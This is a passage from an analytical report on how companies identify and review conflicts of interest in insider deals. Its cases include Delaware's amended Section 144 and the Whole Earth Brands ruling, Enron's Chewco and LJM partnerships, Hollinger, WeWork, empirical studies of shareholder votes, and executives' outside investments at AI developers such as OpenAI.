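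The 2025 amendments to Section 144 moved towards the second view, since a committee's protection can now survive an honest mistake about one member. This also reduces the consequences of careless vetting. Bucilla and Wright (2026) explain that most deals with a controller now need only one of the two approvals that *Match* required.

Even when a sound committee approves a deal, other directors may still face claims. In April 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims against a special committee over a spin-off at Liberty Media, but let the case continue against directors who were not independent and had voted for the deal, according to A&O Shearman's *Chancery Ruling on Non-Independent Director Liability* (2026).

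### The broken wall at Whole Earth Brands

In August 2026 the Court of Chancery gave its first ruling on whether a deal qualified for the new safe harbors. In *Dodiya v. Franklin*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) held that the deal did not qualify, at least at the pleading stage. The facts, which no trial has tested, come from a stockholder's complaint and the company documents it relied on.

Whole Earth Brands made sweeteners and flavorings. In August 2022 its board appointed Michael Franklin as a director, on the recommendation of its executive chairman, Irwin Simon. Franklin's father, Sir Martin Franklin, was already a large stockholder. Michael became interim chief executive at the start of 2023. Ten days later, according to the complaint, he secretly sent his father's investment firm a 54-page report valuing the company at $9.73 a share, when the stock was trading at $3.84. In March he sent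 draft financial results and other confidential information, partly by directing the chief financial officer to send it. Sababa, a company his father controlled, then bought millions of shares at about $3 or less.

On June 25, 2023, Sababa offered $4.00 a share for the rest of the company. The board met the next day. When Steven Cohen, a director, asked about Michael's connections, Michael confirmed that he sat on the board of another of his father's companies but did not comment on Sababa. He then recused himself and left. The directors asked him to sign an undertaking to stay out of discussions about a sale, not to seek or use confidential information about it, and not to share such information with his father or Sababa.

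He returned the document unsigned and heavily modified. On July 14 the board gave him until five o'clock to sign the original, and when he refused, the board put him on paid leave. A law firm investigated whether he had leaked information but did not interview him or collect his documents. The firm reported its findings to the board in October, and he resigned as chief executive the same day but kept his seat on the board.

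The company then let him back in. On October 24 someone sent him the minutes and other materials from the board meetings he had missed. They included unpublished financial results, the special committee's charter and an update on the investigation into his own conduct. A week later he attended a board meeting and heard the special committee report on his father's bid.

The board had formed the committee at the first meeting, with Cohen as chair and Simon and Denise Faltischek as the other members, after concluding that none of the three had a material interest in the proposal. The committee met 20 times but kept minutes of only two meetings. Its bank, Jefferies, had worked for Martin Franklin's companies and allegedly left one current assignment off the list it gave the board. Jefferies approached other possible buyers, but none made an offer. Martin Franklin eventually raised his bid to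 $4.875 a share, although one of the bank's analyses had a midpoint of $7.80.

On February 12, 2024, the committee recommended the deal and the board approved it. The same day, Simon signed a consulting contract with Whole Earth and the buyer that would pay him $1.4 million when the sale closed. The contract was for six months of work that the complaint described as involving few if any real duties, and he had allegedly negotiated it alone with Martin Franklin. It did not exist when the board chose him for the committee, so the original determination could have been correct when made and become wrong during the negotiations.

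Faltischek's position was different because her tie to Simon existed from the start. She worked under him at another company and had earned more than $20 million over two decades from jobs at companies he led. The board's finding, as Will quotes it, covered the members' interests in the proposal but not their relationships with one another.

The plaintiff nevertheless failed to show that the board lacked a disinterested majority. She did not dispute that Cohen and one other director were disinterested. The heightened presumption of disinterestedness for directors of listed companies still applied to two more, since one had only an old business relationship with Simon and the other had served on only one board connected with Martin Franklin. Those four were a majority of the seven directors. Because the full board had authorized the merger, Will did not need to decide whether the committee's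 members were disinterested.

The safe harbor for board approval failed on a different requirement, that the board must not be grossly negligent. The directors knew that Michael Franklin had leaked information, that he had refused to promise not to do it again, and that the investigation was incomplete. Yet they allegedly restored his access to confidential material with no apparent way to prevent or detect another leak. Will wrote that poor information controls would ordinarily be simple negligence, but that these facts could amount to reckless indifference.

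The safe harbor for stockholder approval also failed. The company had told stockholders that after Michael Franklin recused himself, he took no part in meetings about the sale and received no information about it from the company. The board's documents contradicted this, so although stockholders had easily approved the deal, their vote was not informed.

Losing the safe harbors did not make the directors liable. Whole Earth's charter protected them from damages for carelessness, and Will saw no sign that the disinterested directors had acted in bad faith. They had asked for the undertaking, started an investigation and disclosed the earlier leak to stockholders. She dismissed the claims against five directors, including Faltischek, who was not alleged to have known about the consulting contract. Only Michael Franklin and Simon remain defendants on the breach-of-duty claim. Debevoise's *Delaware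 Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) calls the facts egregious and the protections for directors robust.

Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* advises boards to run a process that is not grossly negligent and to describe it accurately. The details of the case suggest more specific precautions. The board identified Michael Franklin's conflict the day after the bid arrived, but routine board papers still reached him four months later, so someone has to check each mailing and agenda while the deal is pending. The restrictions should also cover employees who report to the recused person, as the chief financial officer did, and the board should repeat its questions to committee members before the final vote. These precautions could not have recovered the valuation report, which had left the company more than five months before anyone asked about a conflict.

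### What the statistics can measure

Researchers have looked for the effects of committees mainly in buyouts by controlling stockholders, which lawyers call freeze-outs. In a merger freeze-out, a special committee usually has the power to block the deal. In a tender offer, the controller asks stockholders to sell their shares directly, so a committee has less power to block the deal. After a 2001 Delaware ruling, *In re Siliconix*, tender offers could also avoid entire fairness review. Subramanian (2007) found in *Post-Siliconix Freeze-Outs* that minority stockholders bought out after that ruling received less on average in tender offers than in mergers.

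The result fits the idea that a committee with a veto gets a better price, but the threat of stricter court review could produce the same difference. Controllers also choose which structure to use, and they may choose tender offers for companies that would have fetched lower premiums anyway.

Restrepo (2013) re-examined the ruling's effect in *Do Different Standards of Judicial Review Affect the Gains of Minority Shareholders in Freeze-Out Transactions?* Restrepo and Subramanian (2015) then followed buyouts into a period when Delaware judges were moving towards one test for both structures, and found that dealmakers changed how they structured buyouts as the law changed. This makes periods harder to compare, because the mix of deals changes along with the rules.

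Myers (2009), in *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees*, tested the common belief that litigation committees almost always clear their colleagues. The committees in the study pursued or settled claims against at least one defendant about 40% of the time. This is evidence against that belief, but it does not show that the committees were right in the other 60% of cases or that the settlements were large enough. The cases that reach a litigation committee may also be unusually strong.

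All four studies cover only conflicts that someone had already recognised. A controlling stockholder who buys out the other stockholders is so plainly on both sides of the deal that the board can hardly overlook it, and a litigation committee exists only because a stockholder has accused an insider. The samples exclude deals that a board classified as ordinary business. In the earlier invented example, researchers who studied committees could observe at most 48 of the 100 conflicted decisions.

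To fix this, researchers would need a random sample of a company's contracts, including routine ones, not just more freeze-outs. Outsiders would then have to check each contract for undisclosed or misclassified interests. Companies have little reason to open their files for that, particularly if the findings could help a stockholder sue.

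## Review of deals with insiders: audit committees and shareholder votes

Boards usually reserve special committees for large or unusual conflicts. When a company rents an office from a director or buys software from an executive's brother, the contract normally goes through a routine review instead, and employees below the board are the first to decide whether it counts as a conflict.

### How a contract reaches the audit committee

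A listed American company typically reviews its dealings with insiders in four steps:

1. Staff in purchasing, sales or finance compare the other party's name with a list of insiders, their relatives and their firms, and flag any match.
2. The legal or finance department decides whether the contract falls under the company's policy on related-party transactions. It checks who the other party is, how much money is involved and whether an exemption applies, such as one for ordinary business.
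3. The audit committee, a group of independent directors who oversee the company's accounts, approves the deal, asks for changes or rejects it.
4. The company discloses the deal in its filings if the reporting rules require it, and the outside auditor checks what the accounts disclose.

A contract can drop out of the review process before any director sees it. The staff may not recognise the name of a firm in which a director owns a stake through a fund. Or they may flag the contract correctly, but a lawyer may decide that it is too small or too routine for the policy to cover. The audit committee normally receives the deals that need its approval, but not a list of those the lawyers cleared. The auditor might find one of those later, but auditors tend to start from the company's list of related parties and concentrate on sums large enough to affect the accounts.

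Investors used to know little about this process. In 2006 the SEC began requiring companies to disclose which transactions their policies cover, who applies the policies and whether they are in writing, according to *Economic Consequences of Corporate Governance Disclosure*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The 2020 paper of the same name found that S&P 1500 companies had significantly fewer related-party transactions after they started disclosing their policies. Companies may hesitate over a deal if outsiders can see who is supposed to approve it. But the SEC also raised its reporting threshold from $60,000 to $120,000 in 2006, so any comparison across that year has to account for small deals that companies still made but no longer had to report.

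### Chewco, the conflict that nobody ruled on

Enron, a Houston energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that its accounts had been wrong since 1997. A committee of three Enron directors investigated the company's dealings with partnerships that its own employees ran. The committee's *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), usually known as the Powers Report, describes two different failures.

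In 1997 Enron wanted to buy a California pension fund out of a joint venture for $383 million. Unless a new partner took the fund's place, Enron would have to add the venture's debt to its own balance sheet. Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's finance group, proposed to manage and invest in the new partner, which he called Chewco.

Enron's lawyers told Fastow that managing Chewco would require approval under the company's code of conduct and disclosure in Enron's proxy statement. Michael Kopper, who reported to Fastow, then became its manager instead. Kopper was not a senior officer, so the proxy rules did not require Enron to disclose his role.

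Enron's code of conduct applied to Kopper because it covered every full-time employee. He had to disclose his interest in writing to Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, and Lay had to find that it would not harm the company. Lay told investigators that nobody had asked him to make that finding and that he did not know Kopper. Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, said he had approved Kopper's role on Fastow's recommendation, but the code did not give Skilling that power.

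The deal did reach some of Enron's directors, because Chewco needed Enron to guarantee its loans. In November 1997 Fastow presented the deal to the board's executive committee on a conference call and, according to the minutes, described Chewco as unaffiliated with Enron. Kopper was on the call, but the minutes do not mention his interest in Chewco. The directors therefore approved the financing without knowing about the conflict of interest.

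The proxy rules were too narrow because they depended on an employee's rank, so a senior officer could avoid them by sending a subordinate. The code was broad enough, but nobody took the matter to the one person who could decide it.

Kopper and his domestic partner invested $125,000 in Chewco. When Enron later negotiated to buy Chewco out, its treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, suggested they receive a return of $1 million. McMahon said Fastow came back with a figure of $10 million, and the pair eventually received about $10.5 million. Enron then paid Chewco a further $2.6 million to cover taxes, although one of Enron's lawyers said he had told Fastow that the company did not owe the money.

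### The LJM partnerships, where the controls failed

The board knew about Fastow's next conflict from the start. In June 1999 Fastow, by then chief financial officer, asked permission to run a partnership called LJM1 that would do business with Enron. In October he proposed a much larger one, LJM2. Enron's code required a finding that his role would not adversely affect the company, and the directors ratified that finding after discussing the conflict. They expected LJM2 to be another buyer for assets Enron wanted to sell, and they adopted controls to keep the terms fair.

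Over the next two years Enron made more than 20 deals with the partnerships. Winokur had been on the board at the time, so only Powers and Troubh assessed its conduct. They found large gaps between the controls that the directors expected and what Enron's managers and committees did:

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| The chief accounting officer and chief risk officer would review every deal | The accounting officer mainly checked that the business units had signed off, and some deals apparently reached neither officer |
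| Skilling would approve every deal | His signature was missing from many approval sheets, and he said he would sign if the other two had |
| Enron's negotiators would not report to Fastow | In at least 13 deals with LJM2, they did |
| The audit committee would review the deals once a year | The reviews reportedly lasted 10 to 15 minutes and did not cover the specific economic terms |
| The compensation committee would review Fastow's income from the partnerships | Nobody asked him for the amount until October 2001 |

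Enron's approval sheets for deals with insiders came with some boxes already checked, so the person signing had only to agree that the company had followed its procedures. One question was whether any third party had advised Enron that the deal was unfair to it. The answer would be "no", which counted in the deal's favor, even if nobody had asked a third party. Some deals closed before anyone had finished the sheet.

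Fastow also had power over people who negotiated for Enron. McMahon, who reported to him, complained to Skilling in March 2000 that he was negotiating against his own boss and felt "pressured to do a deal" that he thought was bad for Enron. Skilling recalled discussing only McMahon's pay. McMahon soon moved to another job at Enron, and neither he nor Skilling told the board.

Some of what the directors heard was incomplete or misleading. The list of LJM deals for 1999 omitted two of the ten transactions. In May 2000 Fastow told the finance committee that LJM2 expected an annual return of 17.95%, but in October he showed LJM2's investors a projection of 51%. He also told the directors that he spent about three hours a week on the partnerships. He made at least $30 million from them.

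The most damaging deals were supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments, but they relied mainly on Enron's own stock, so no outsider took on much of the risk. Even a careful reviewer would have missed this if they checked only whether the price was fair. Powers and Troubh concluded that the board should not have approved a conflict that needed so many controls.

Enron repeated the mistake when it investigated the LJM deals. In August 2001 an employee, Sherron Watkins, warned Lay about the accounting for some of them. Enron hired the law firm Vinson & Elkins to investigate, although Lay and the general counsel knew the firm had worked on those deals. The firm agreed not to question the accounting and advised that no wider investigation was necessary. By choosing this firm, Lay and the general counsel decided that its earlier work did not disqualify it, even though it had a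 stake in the findings.

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, called the Powers Report "nothing more than a self-review" that shifted blame away from the board, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002). The objection has some merit, because the investigators were Enron directors who could not compel outsiders to give evidence, and Fastow and Kopper declined to answer most of their questions. But the report also severely criticized the board, and Andersen had its own reputation to defend. It had billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and LJM deals in addition to its audit fees.

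A disclosure rule that covered all employees might have exposed Chewco, but it would have made little difference to LJM, because the board had already recognised that conflict.

### Hollinger and WeWork

At Hollinger International, publisher of the *Chicago Sun-Times*, the audit committee had the power to refuse deals with insiders but seems hardly to have used it. A special committee later investigated payments to Conrad Black, the former chief executive. Its counsel was a firm run by Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman. *Report of Investigation* (Paris, Savage and Seitz, 2004), often called the Breeden report, sets out the committee's findings under the heading "A Corporate Kleptocracy". According to The New York Sun's *Black Accused of Running a ‘Corporate Kleptocracy’*, the committee accused Black and the controlling shareholders of taking $400 million from the company, equal to 95%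 of its net income over seven years.

Investment Executive's *Lord Black's board* (2004) recounts that Hollinger's lawyer told investigators there had been no need to "slip" anything past the audit committee because it "routinely approved" everything. One former director admitted that he had asked few questions because he relied on Black. Several directors said that Black had misled them about some transactions. That may be true, but a committee is easy to mislead when it depends on the insider for its facts.

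WeWork, which rents out office space, publicly disclosed deals with its founder, Adam Neumann, only after making them. Its August 2019 prospectus for a planned share offering disclosed that Neumann owned stakes in buildings WeWork leased, and that the company had given a firm linked to him equity worth $5.9 million for trademarks on the word "we". After public criticism, the company reversed the trademark deal. The criticism, along with investors' doubts about the company's losses and valuation, led it to withdraw the offering in September. Prospective investors could refuse to buy shares, but they had no say in leases WeWork had already signed.

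### Insider deals and company value

These cases are famous because they went badly. To find out whether deals with insiders usually harm a company, researchers have to compare many companies, including ones that never had a scandal.

Kohlbeck and Mayhew (2010), in *Valuation of firms that disclose related party transactions*, used disclosures from 2001 to compare companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies. Companies that disclosed deals with insiders had significantly lower market valuations than companies that did not, and their later stock returns were marginally lower. The discount varied with the type of deal and the insider involved. Kohlbeck, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Do related party transactions affect family firm valuations?*, found that family firms led by their founders were more likely to deal with insiders, and that disclosing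 these deals reduced the premium at which the market normally values such firms.

Whether the deal or the board seat came first seems to matter. Suppose a company has bought parts from a supplier for ten years and then invites the supplier's owner onto its board. The contract becomes a related-party transaction, but the company agreed to it when the owner was an outsider. If the owner instead joins the board before winning the contract, he may have used his position to get it.

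*Not All Related Party Transactions (RPTs) Are the Same* (Ryngaert and Thomas, 2012) separates deals that began before the insider tie from those that began after it. The total volume of insider deals had no significant link with profitability or Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. The earlier deals were harmless at worst, and companies with more of them had a higher Tobin's Q. The later deals were associated with lower operating profits and a greater likelihood of financial distress, and share prices fell significantly when companies first disclosed them.

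These are associations, and the cause could run the other way. A struggling company might turn to its insiders for loans or contracts because nobody else will deal with it. Weak management could also lead to both insider deals and poor results. In *Discussion of "Are related party transactions red flags?"*, Jorgensen and Morley (2017) describe later work by Kohlbeck and Mayhew that links deals with directors, officers and major shareholders to a poor "tone at the top" and to managers who negotiate for lower-quality audits.

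All of these studies also count only disclosed deals, so such a count would have missed Chewco until 2001. The true cost of insider deals could be higher than the estimates if companies tend to hide the worst ones. It could also be lower, because an honest company that reports every small contract may appear to have more deals than it would if it applied the rules loosely.

### A vote by outside shareholders

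Independent directors often owe their seats to the controlling shareholder whose deals they review. Several jurisdictions, including Canada, Hong Kong, India and Israel, therefore require some form of approval by a majority of the minority, meaning most of the votes cast by shareholders with no personal stake in the deal. Delaware encourages such votes but does not require them.

A shareholder vote still requires a conflict determination, because someone has to decide whether the deal is large enough to go to the shareholders and which of them are too close to the insider to vote.

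India introduced a binding shareholder vote on large insider deals in its Companies Act of 2013, after a scandal at Satyam, a technology company. *Majority-of-Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Can Reduce Expropriation* (Li, 2022) summarises a study of the rule. Of 348 resolutions on insider deals in the first two years, 34 (9.77%) had more than 25% of votes against them. Only 0.56% of other resolutions at the same companies met that much opposition.

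To measure deterrence, Li compared companies more likely to be affected by the rule with companies less likely to be affected, before and after the change. The more exposed companies reduced their insider deals, relative to their assets, by an economically significant amount. Share prices rose on news that made the rule more likely to pass. The remaining deals became more closely associated with profitability, which suggests that the vote discouraged bad deals more than good ones. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, and India reformed other parts of its company law at the same time.

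### Israeli executives' pay

Israel offers a cleaner test. Before 2011, controlling shareholders and their relatives who worked for a listed company needed approval from only a third of minority shareholders for their pay, and the approval never expired. A reform then required a majority and a new vote every three years. Executives unrelated to the controller were not subject to the new rule, so researchers could use their pay as a benchmark.

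*The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (Fried, Kamar and Yafeh, 2019) uses data on about 4,900 executives at 554 companies from 2008 to 2015. After the reform, controllers and their relatives earned 13% to 17% less than they would have without it. Their median pay barely changed in absolute terms, but some took large cuts. Rami Levy, who controlled and ran a supermarket chain, halved his bonus to win approval. Of the 773 pay packages that the minority approved under the new rule, 36% came with a pay cut, about twice the rate for other kinds of approval.

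Before the reform, about 6% of controllers and their relatives dropped off their company's list of highest-paid executives each year. Afterwards, 9% to 12% did. About 50 of those who dropped off stayed in their jobs for little or no pay, and unrelated executives replaced about 30 others.

This evidence is stronger than that from most studies of votes because the three-year deadline forced companies to hold a vote. Elsewhere, insiders can choose when to propose a deal and wait until they expect to win. But lower pay did not detectably raise company value, perhaps because the pay was small compared with the companies' assets.

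Pay is also unusually easy to classify. It benefits the executive who receives it, and for these votes Israeli law presumed that a shareholder with 25% of the shares was a controller unless someone else held half. The results are therefore weaker evidence about contracts whose classification could be disputed.

### Proposals that never reach the board

Most insider deals that reach a vote pass. Malenko, Masulis and Wang (2026), in *How Shareholder Voice Shapes Board Agendas*, studied 1.2 million proposals to the boards of 3,658 Chinese listed companies between 2005 and 2018. Boards rejected only 53 of 77,644 proposals for major related-party transactions, or about 1 in 1,465. This may be because boards would approve almost anything, or because insiders knew which deals would fail and never proposed them.

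A change in disclosure after 2014 let the researchers look for evidence of the second explanation. Companies on the Shenzhen exchange began to report the number of small shareholders, those with less than 5% of the stock, at their meetings, and showed these shareholders' opposition next to each proposal. Shanghai companies reported the opposition less prominently, at the end of the voting results. If opposition became more embarrassing in Shenzhen, the directors whom small shareholders had appointed should have gained bargaining power.

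Compared with Shanghai, insider deals became less common on the agendas of Shenzhen boards that had more directors appointed by shareholders with between 4% and 5%. There was no significant overall effect for directors appointed by shareholders with slightly more than 5%, whom the change did not cover. The number of insider deals that did not need a shareholder vote also fell. Malenko and colleagues think this is because unhappy shareholders could retaliate against the insider's other proposals.

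The seven Chinese directors the researchers interviewed said that directors are active before board meetings, so a low rejection rate is weak evidence that nobody objects. But fewer insider deals on an agenda, like fewer in a company's filings, could mean either that insiders dropped bad proposals or that they found ways to make deals without asking the board.

Votes can also discourage good deals. Jin and Wu, in *The impact of the classified voting system on corporate investment*, examined a Chinese rule that required minority shareholders to approve managers' proposals. Under the rule, companies' investment became less responsive to profitability, and the part of their value that depended on growth opportunities fell. They attribute this to giving decisions to people who know less about the business than its managers.

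According to *How to Effectively Regulate Related-Party Transactions* (2022), the evidence on shareholder votes on deals with insiders is mixed, and a badly designed vote can add costs without providing real scrutiny. The paper recommends votes mainly on relatively large deals and at companies with substantial institutional shareholders, who have more reason to study the terms. This would save effort, but it would also give insiders who want to avoid a vote a stronger incentive to keep their deals small.

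### Relabelling a deal to avoid review

An insider can avoid review by changing the size of a deal, the person who makes it or the name the company gives it. If a policy sends contracts above $1 million to the audit committee, a director's firm could take two contracts for $600,000 each instead of one for $1.2 million. Rules often count a series of similar deals together, but somebody has to notice that the deals are related. The risk is greater where the same people run several companies that trade with one another, as Elon Musk's companies do, because each contract is easier to present as one of many.

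Thresholds also burden honest companies. In *Which Related Party Transactions Should Be Subject to Ex Ante Review*, Engert and Florstedt (2019) used German companies' 2017 accounts to estimate how many companies new European rules would affect. If the threshold had been 1% of a company's assets, between 17% and 33% of listed German companies would have had to announce at least one deal. They recommend using more than one measure of size, such as assets and sales. This could leave fewer companies close to the threshold, so fewer would have a reason to spend money on staying below it.

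Fried, Kamar and Yafeh predict that companies will shrink insider deals to avoid review, but there is little direct evidence that companies do this. The evidence from executive pay is better. According to research they cite, when South Korea began requiring disclosure of directors' pay above a certain amount, some directors took pay cuts or gave up their formal positions to avoid it. The pay cuts were a real change, but directors who gave up their positions may have kept the same influence. At Enron, Kopper's role in Chewco is a documented case of avoiding a requirement by changing the person involved.

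Plotting deals by value can reveal resized ones as an unnatural cluster just below the threshold. *Controlling Shareholders*, a paper on deals between companies and their controllers, traces this technique to 2010 work by the economist Emmanuel Saez, who used it to study taxpayers. The technique could detect a cluster of $990,000 contracts under a $1 million limit, but not a contract that someone had called ordinary business, because that label doesn't depend on a number.

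The Israeli study illustrates the difficulty. At 108 large companies, the value of insider deals other than pay, relative to assets, fell by slightly more than half after the reform. The new vote may have deterred those deals. But it did not apply to transactions in the ordinary course of business, so companies that wanted to avoid the vote had a reason to describe more of their deals that way. Fried and colleagues caution that firm conclusions would require more data and a measure of how much insiders gained from each deal.

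## Financial interests at AI developers

AI developers buy computing power, electricity and data under contracts that can be worth billions of dollars, sometimes from companies in which their own executives, directors or major investors have a stake. This happens at OpenAI, Elon Musk's companies and Anthropic. Outsiders can learn the least about OpenAI because its shares do not trade on an exchange.

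Tesla, SpaceX and Anthropic are all listed on Nasdaq, so they must follow Item 404, the SEC's rule on reporting related-party transactions. The rule defines related persons as directors, executive officers, their close relatives, and owners of more than 5% of any class of voting stock. Nasdaq also requires the audit committee, or another independent body of the board, to review the transactions that Item 404 covers. The committee's duty therefore starts only after someone at the company has concluded that Item 404 applies.

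OpenAI does not have to follow either rule, so a great deal depends on its own policies.

### What OpenAI's directors knew about Altman's investments

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board did not mention his investments at the time. But according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, directors were uneasy about how little they knew about his start-up holdings. Some of those who voted to remove him reportedly thought they could not tell how he might gain from deals he was making for OpenAI.

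The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed Altman's firing for the new board and found a breakdown in trust, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* OpenAI published only a summary, according to which Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The summary included no finding on whether he had properly disclosed his investments. Former directors who fired him have reportedly complained about him, but Altman testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice.

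Altman has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, some of which have done business with OpenAI. He has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a credit line that he uses to invest in more start-ups. He owns no OpenAI shares directly, but he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI paid him $66,000 in 2024.

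People sometimes cite Altman's lack of OpenAI shares as evidence that he isn't motivated by money, but it also means that if OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $100 million, he would lose almost nothing as an owner. If he owned part of the supplier, he would share in the gain. Musk, by contrast, had a reason not to let Tesla pay too much for SolarCity, because he owned a stake in Tesla.

After Altman's return, the new board tightened its conflict policy and created an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. OpenAI did not publish the details, so outsiders don't know whether the policy defines conflicts by a closed list or an open standard, or whether the committee sees a proposal before staff start working on it.

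### The Helion proposal

The *Journal* reported that Altman proposed the Helion investment when the fusion company was behind on its technical commitments and running low on cash. OpenAI would have supplied about $500 million of a $1 billion funding round that valued Helion at around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation.

Altman confirmed at the trial that he owned roughly a third of Helion, a stake worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s stake in Helion Energy draws scrutiny* (2026). At the proposed valuation, it would have been worth more than $11 billion on paper. OpenAI's money would have bought only about 1.4% of Helion, but people usually value a private company at the price in its latest funding round, so even a small purchase can raise the stated value of everyone's shares. Altman might not have been able to sell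 at that price, but a higher valuation can support a larger loan.

OpenAI staff who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology was viable. Some reportedly stayed out of an internal channel about the deal because they feared their messages could become evidence in court. Staying out is sensible for an employee, but it leaves an audit committee with less written criticism.

OpenAI declined to invest, so Altman evidently could not get whatever he wanted. What his recusal contributed is less clear. He could keep to the limited recusal he described in court and still propose the deal, suggest its size and urge colleagues to support it. A stricter policy would have required him to take the idea to the audit committee first. He could then have answered the committee's questions, but not promoted the deal to people who report to him.

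Altman also reportedly asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, personally handled the deal that followed. OpenAI was not a party to that deal, so a rule about OpenAI's own transactions would not cover it, whether SoftBank invested because it liked Helion or because it wanted to please the head of a company it was about to invest in.

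The two companies continued to deal with each other after the refusal. OpenAI signed a separate agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035. Helion cited that agreement to prospective investors when it was seeking $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. At that valuation, Altman's one-third stake would be worth about $5 billion, three times its value in late 2025. It is unclear how much of the increase came from the OpenAI agreement, but the option to buy power could have helped Helion even if OpenAI never bought any.

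Altman testified that OpenAI had not yet received any power from Helion, and that a 2024 agreement had given it the opportunity to buy some. He knew of a second agreement, from March 2026, but was not familiar with its details, as one would expect if an information wall were working. He left Helion's board the same month, and a Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that he had recused himself from a potential deal with OpenAI. Altman and Helion are both interested parties, so dated minutes from the audit committee would be better evidence, particularly if they recorded when the committee first heard of the proposal.

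### Stoke Space, Merge Labs and Greg Brockman

Two other proposals involving Altman raise different questions of definition. In the summer of 2025 he proposed to Stoke Space, a rocket maker, that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. The *Journal* reported that his husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, their family office. People close to OpenAI later said the talks were no longer active. Most conflict rules count a spouse's investments, so this proposal would be easy to classify if the body making the decision knew about the investment.

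Merge Labs, which develops brain-computer interfaces, is a harder case. Altman helped establish it and sits on its board, but he holds no equity. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was backing the company. His board seat would count as a conflict under the Model Business Corporation Act's closed list, but generally not under Item 404, which excludes interests that come only from being a director of the other company.

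Item 404 has a similar exclusion for small shareholdings. A company generally doesn't have to disclose an interest that comes only from owning part of the other company if all the related persons together own less than 10%. If OpenAI goes ahead with the stock market listing it is considering, it might not have to report a large contract with a start-up in which Altman held 8%, even if his stake were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. For someone with hundreds of investments, this exclusion could matter more than the $120,000 threshold. At the trial, Musk's lawyers also drew attention to OpenAI's dealings with two companies in which Altman has a stake, the payments company Stripe and the chip maker Cerebras, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

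The trial also revealed financial interests held by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. He holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman has backed and owns a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to the House Oversight Committee's letter, which cites Reuters. These disclosures are not a finding of wrongdoing, and Brockman may have told OpenAI about the stakes long before the trial.

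Altman's recusals are complicated because Brockman is one of the people who might take over a deal when Altman steps aside, and Brockman could own part of the same supplier. But Reuters put Brockman's stake in OpenAI at nearly $30 billion, so he would lose heavily if the company repeatedly made bad deals. A determining body would have to compare the two interests for each transaction. It would also need to ask about his relationship with Altman, since a shared fund can connect two people even when the sums are small for both.

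### The House inquiry

The House committee's chairman, James Comer, wrote to Altman on May 8, 2026. He said the committee was investigating whether executives use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of other companies they have an interest in. He asked for a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer, general counsel or another officer who oversees the audit committee's work. He also requested all documents since 2015 about the audit committee, along with every current and past conflict-of-interest policy for directors and officers. The deadline was May 22.

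The allegations in Comer's letter are based on news reports and trial disclosures, and the letter makes no findings. Six Republican state attorneys general separately urged the SEC to investigate allegations that Altman had pressed OpenAI to invest in companies he partly owned, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*.

The request still covers the right documents. The policies would show how OpenAI defines a conflict and whether it changed the definition after 2023. The committee's papers could show whether it classified the Helion proposal before or after Altman began promoting it. But Congress does not have to publish what it receives, so the public might not learn any of this even if OpenAI complies fully.

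### Independent "in the determination of the PBC Board"

In October 2025, OpenAI signed a public agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), who had the power to challenge its restructuring. Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the directors of OpenAI's for-profit arm, the PBC, to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and they must, "in the determination of the PBC Board", have no relationship or interest "that could compromise their judgment".

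The standard is stricter than the one in Delaware's statute, because a tie that *could* compromise someone's judgement is easier to find than one that would "reasonably be expected to impair" it. But the board makes the determination, so a tie counts only if the directors think it matters. Stock exchanges also let boards make this judgement, but they add fixed limits on payments and past employment that a friendly board cannot waive. Paragraph 15's only fixed limit is its ban on employees and managers. It also doesn't exclude Altman, who sits on the board, from the discussion of whether his colleagues are independent of him.

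Paragraph 16 requires "robust" governance guidelines and conflict-of-interest policies, and three committees at the PBC made up only of independent directors: Audit & Risk, Compensation, and Nominating & Governance. The board's view of who is independent therefore determines who can join the committee best placed to review executives' conflicts, so one generous finding of independence could affect many later decisions. The paragraph doesn't define "robust" or require OpenAI to publish the policies.

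The Attorney General can take a dispute to court in San Francisco, which gives the board some reason to avoid implausible findings. He would first need to learn of the tie. Because the text leaves the judgement to the directors, he would then probably have to show that the board did not make the determination honestly, or that no reasonable board could have made it.

OpenAI's appointment of two bankers in July 2026 shows how a board might have to judge whether a decision involves a conflict of interest. David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American custody bank BNY, joined the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and its public benefit corporation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers. Two watchdog groups had earlier raised a similar concern about three other directors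 whose businesses use OpenAI's products or could benefit from its growth, including the chairman, Bret Taylor.

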